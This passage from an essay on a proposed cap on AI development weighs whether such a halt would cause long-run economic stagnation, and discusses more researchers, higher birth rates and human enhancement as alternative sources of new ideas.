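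The cap also conflicts with the most hopeful rows in the table. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone creates AI that could automate AI research, but a system that could replace researchers in biology or physics could probably replace many AI researchers too. If existing systems can do this, the halt has come too late for its purpose, and governments would have to control how people use those systems as well as how companies train new ones. If they cannot, AI under the cap would remain a useful assistant, and the world would still depend on human researchers.

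A cap on AI would lead to general stagnation only if the population also kept shrinking for centuries, ideas kept getting harder to find, and nobody found another way to produce them. The cap would not cause the first two conditions, but it would rule out better AI as one way to offset them.

### More researchers or better ones

Jones's model counts everyone as a possible inventor, but very few people do research for a living. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, fewer than one person in 800. If that share gradually rose tenfold and the new researchers were as productive as today's, the ceiling in the example would approach 3.9 times today's technology. In practice, some would duplicate each other's work, and the most talented people may already be researchers, at least in rich countries. In poor countries, many talented children never get the education they would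 need to do research. Employing more researchers takes money and teachers, and governments that fear a dangerous technology would have no obvious reason to forbid that.

Governments could also try to raise birth rates, though they have had little lasting success so far. Jones mentions that medicine might eventually reduce deaths enough for the population to grow despite small families, or that groups with many children might come to make up most of humanity. Either change would help only if the additional people lived in a society that still valued research.

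Human enhancement is the most radical alternative and the most likely to face bans itself. Many countries already prohibit pregnancies with edited embryos. American clinics can legally test embryos for genes associated with intelligence and let parents choose among them, but the expected gains are small, and the children would need about 25 years to become researchers. A public frightened enough to stop AI might reject enhancement too, as Alexander expects. But people can support a ban on AI without opposing enhancement, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they suggest enhancement alongside their ban on superintelligence.
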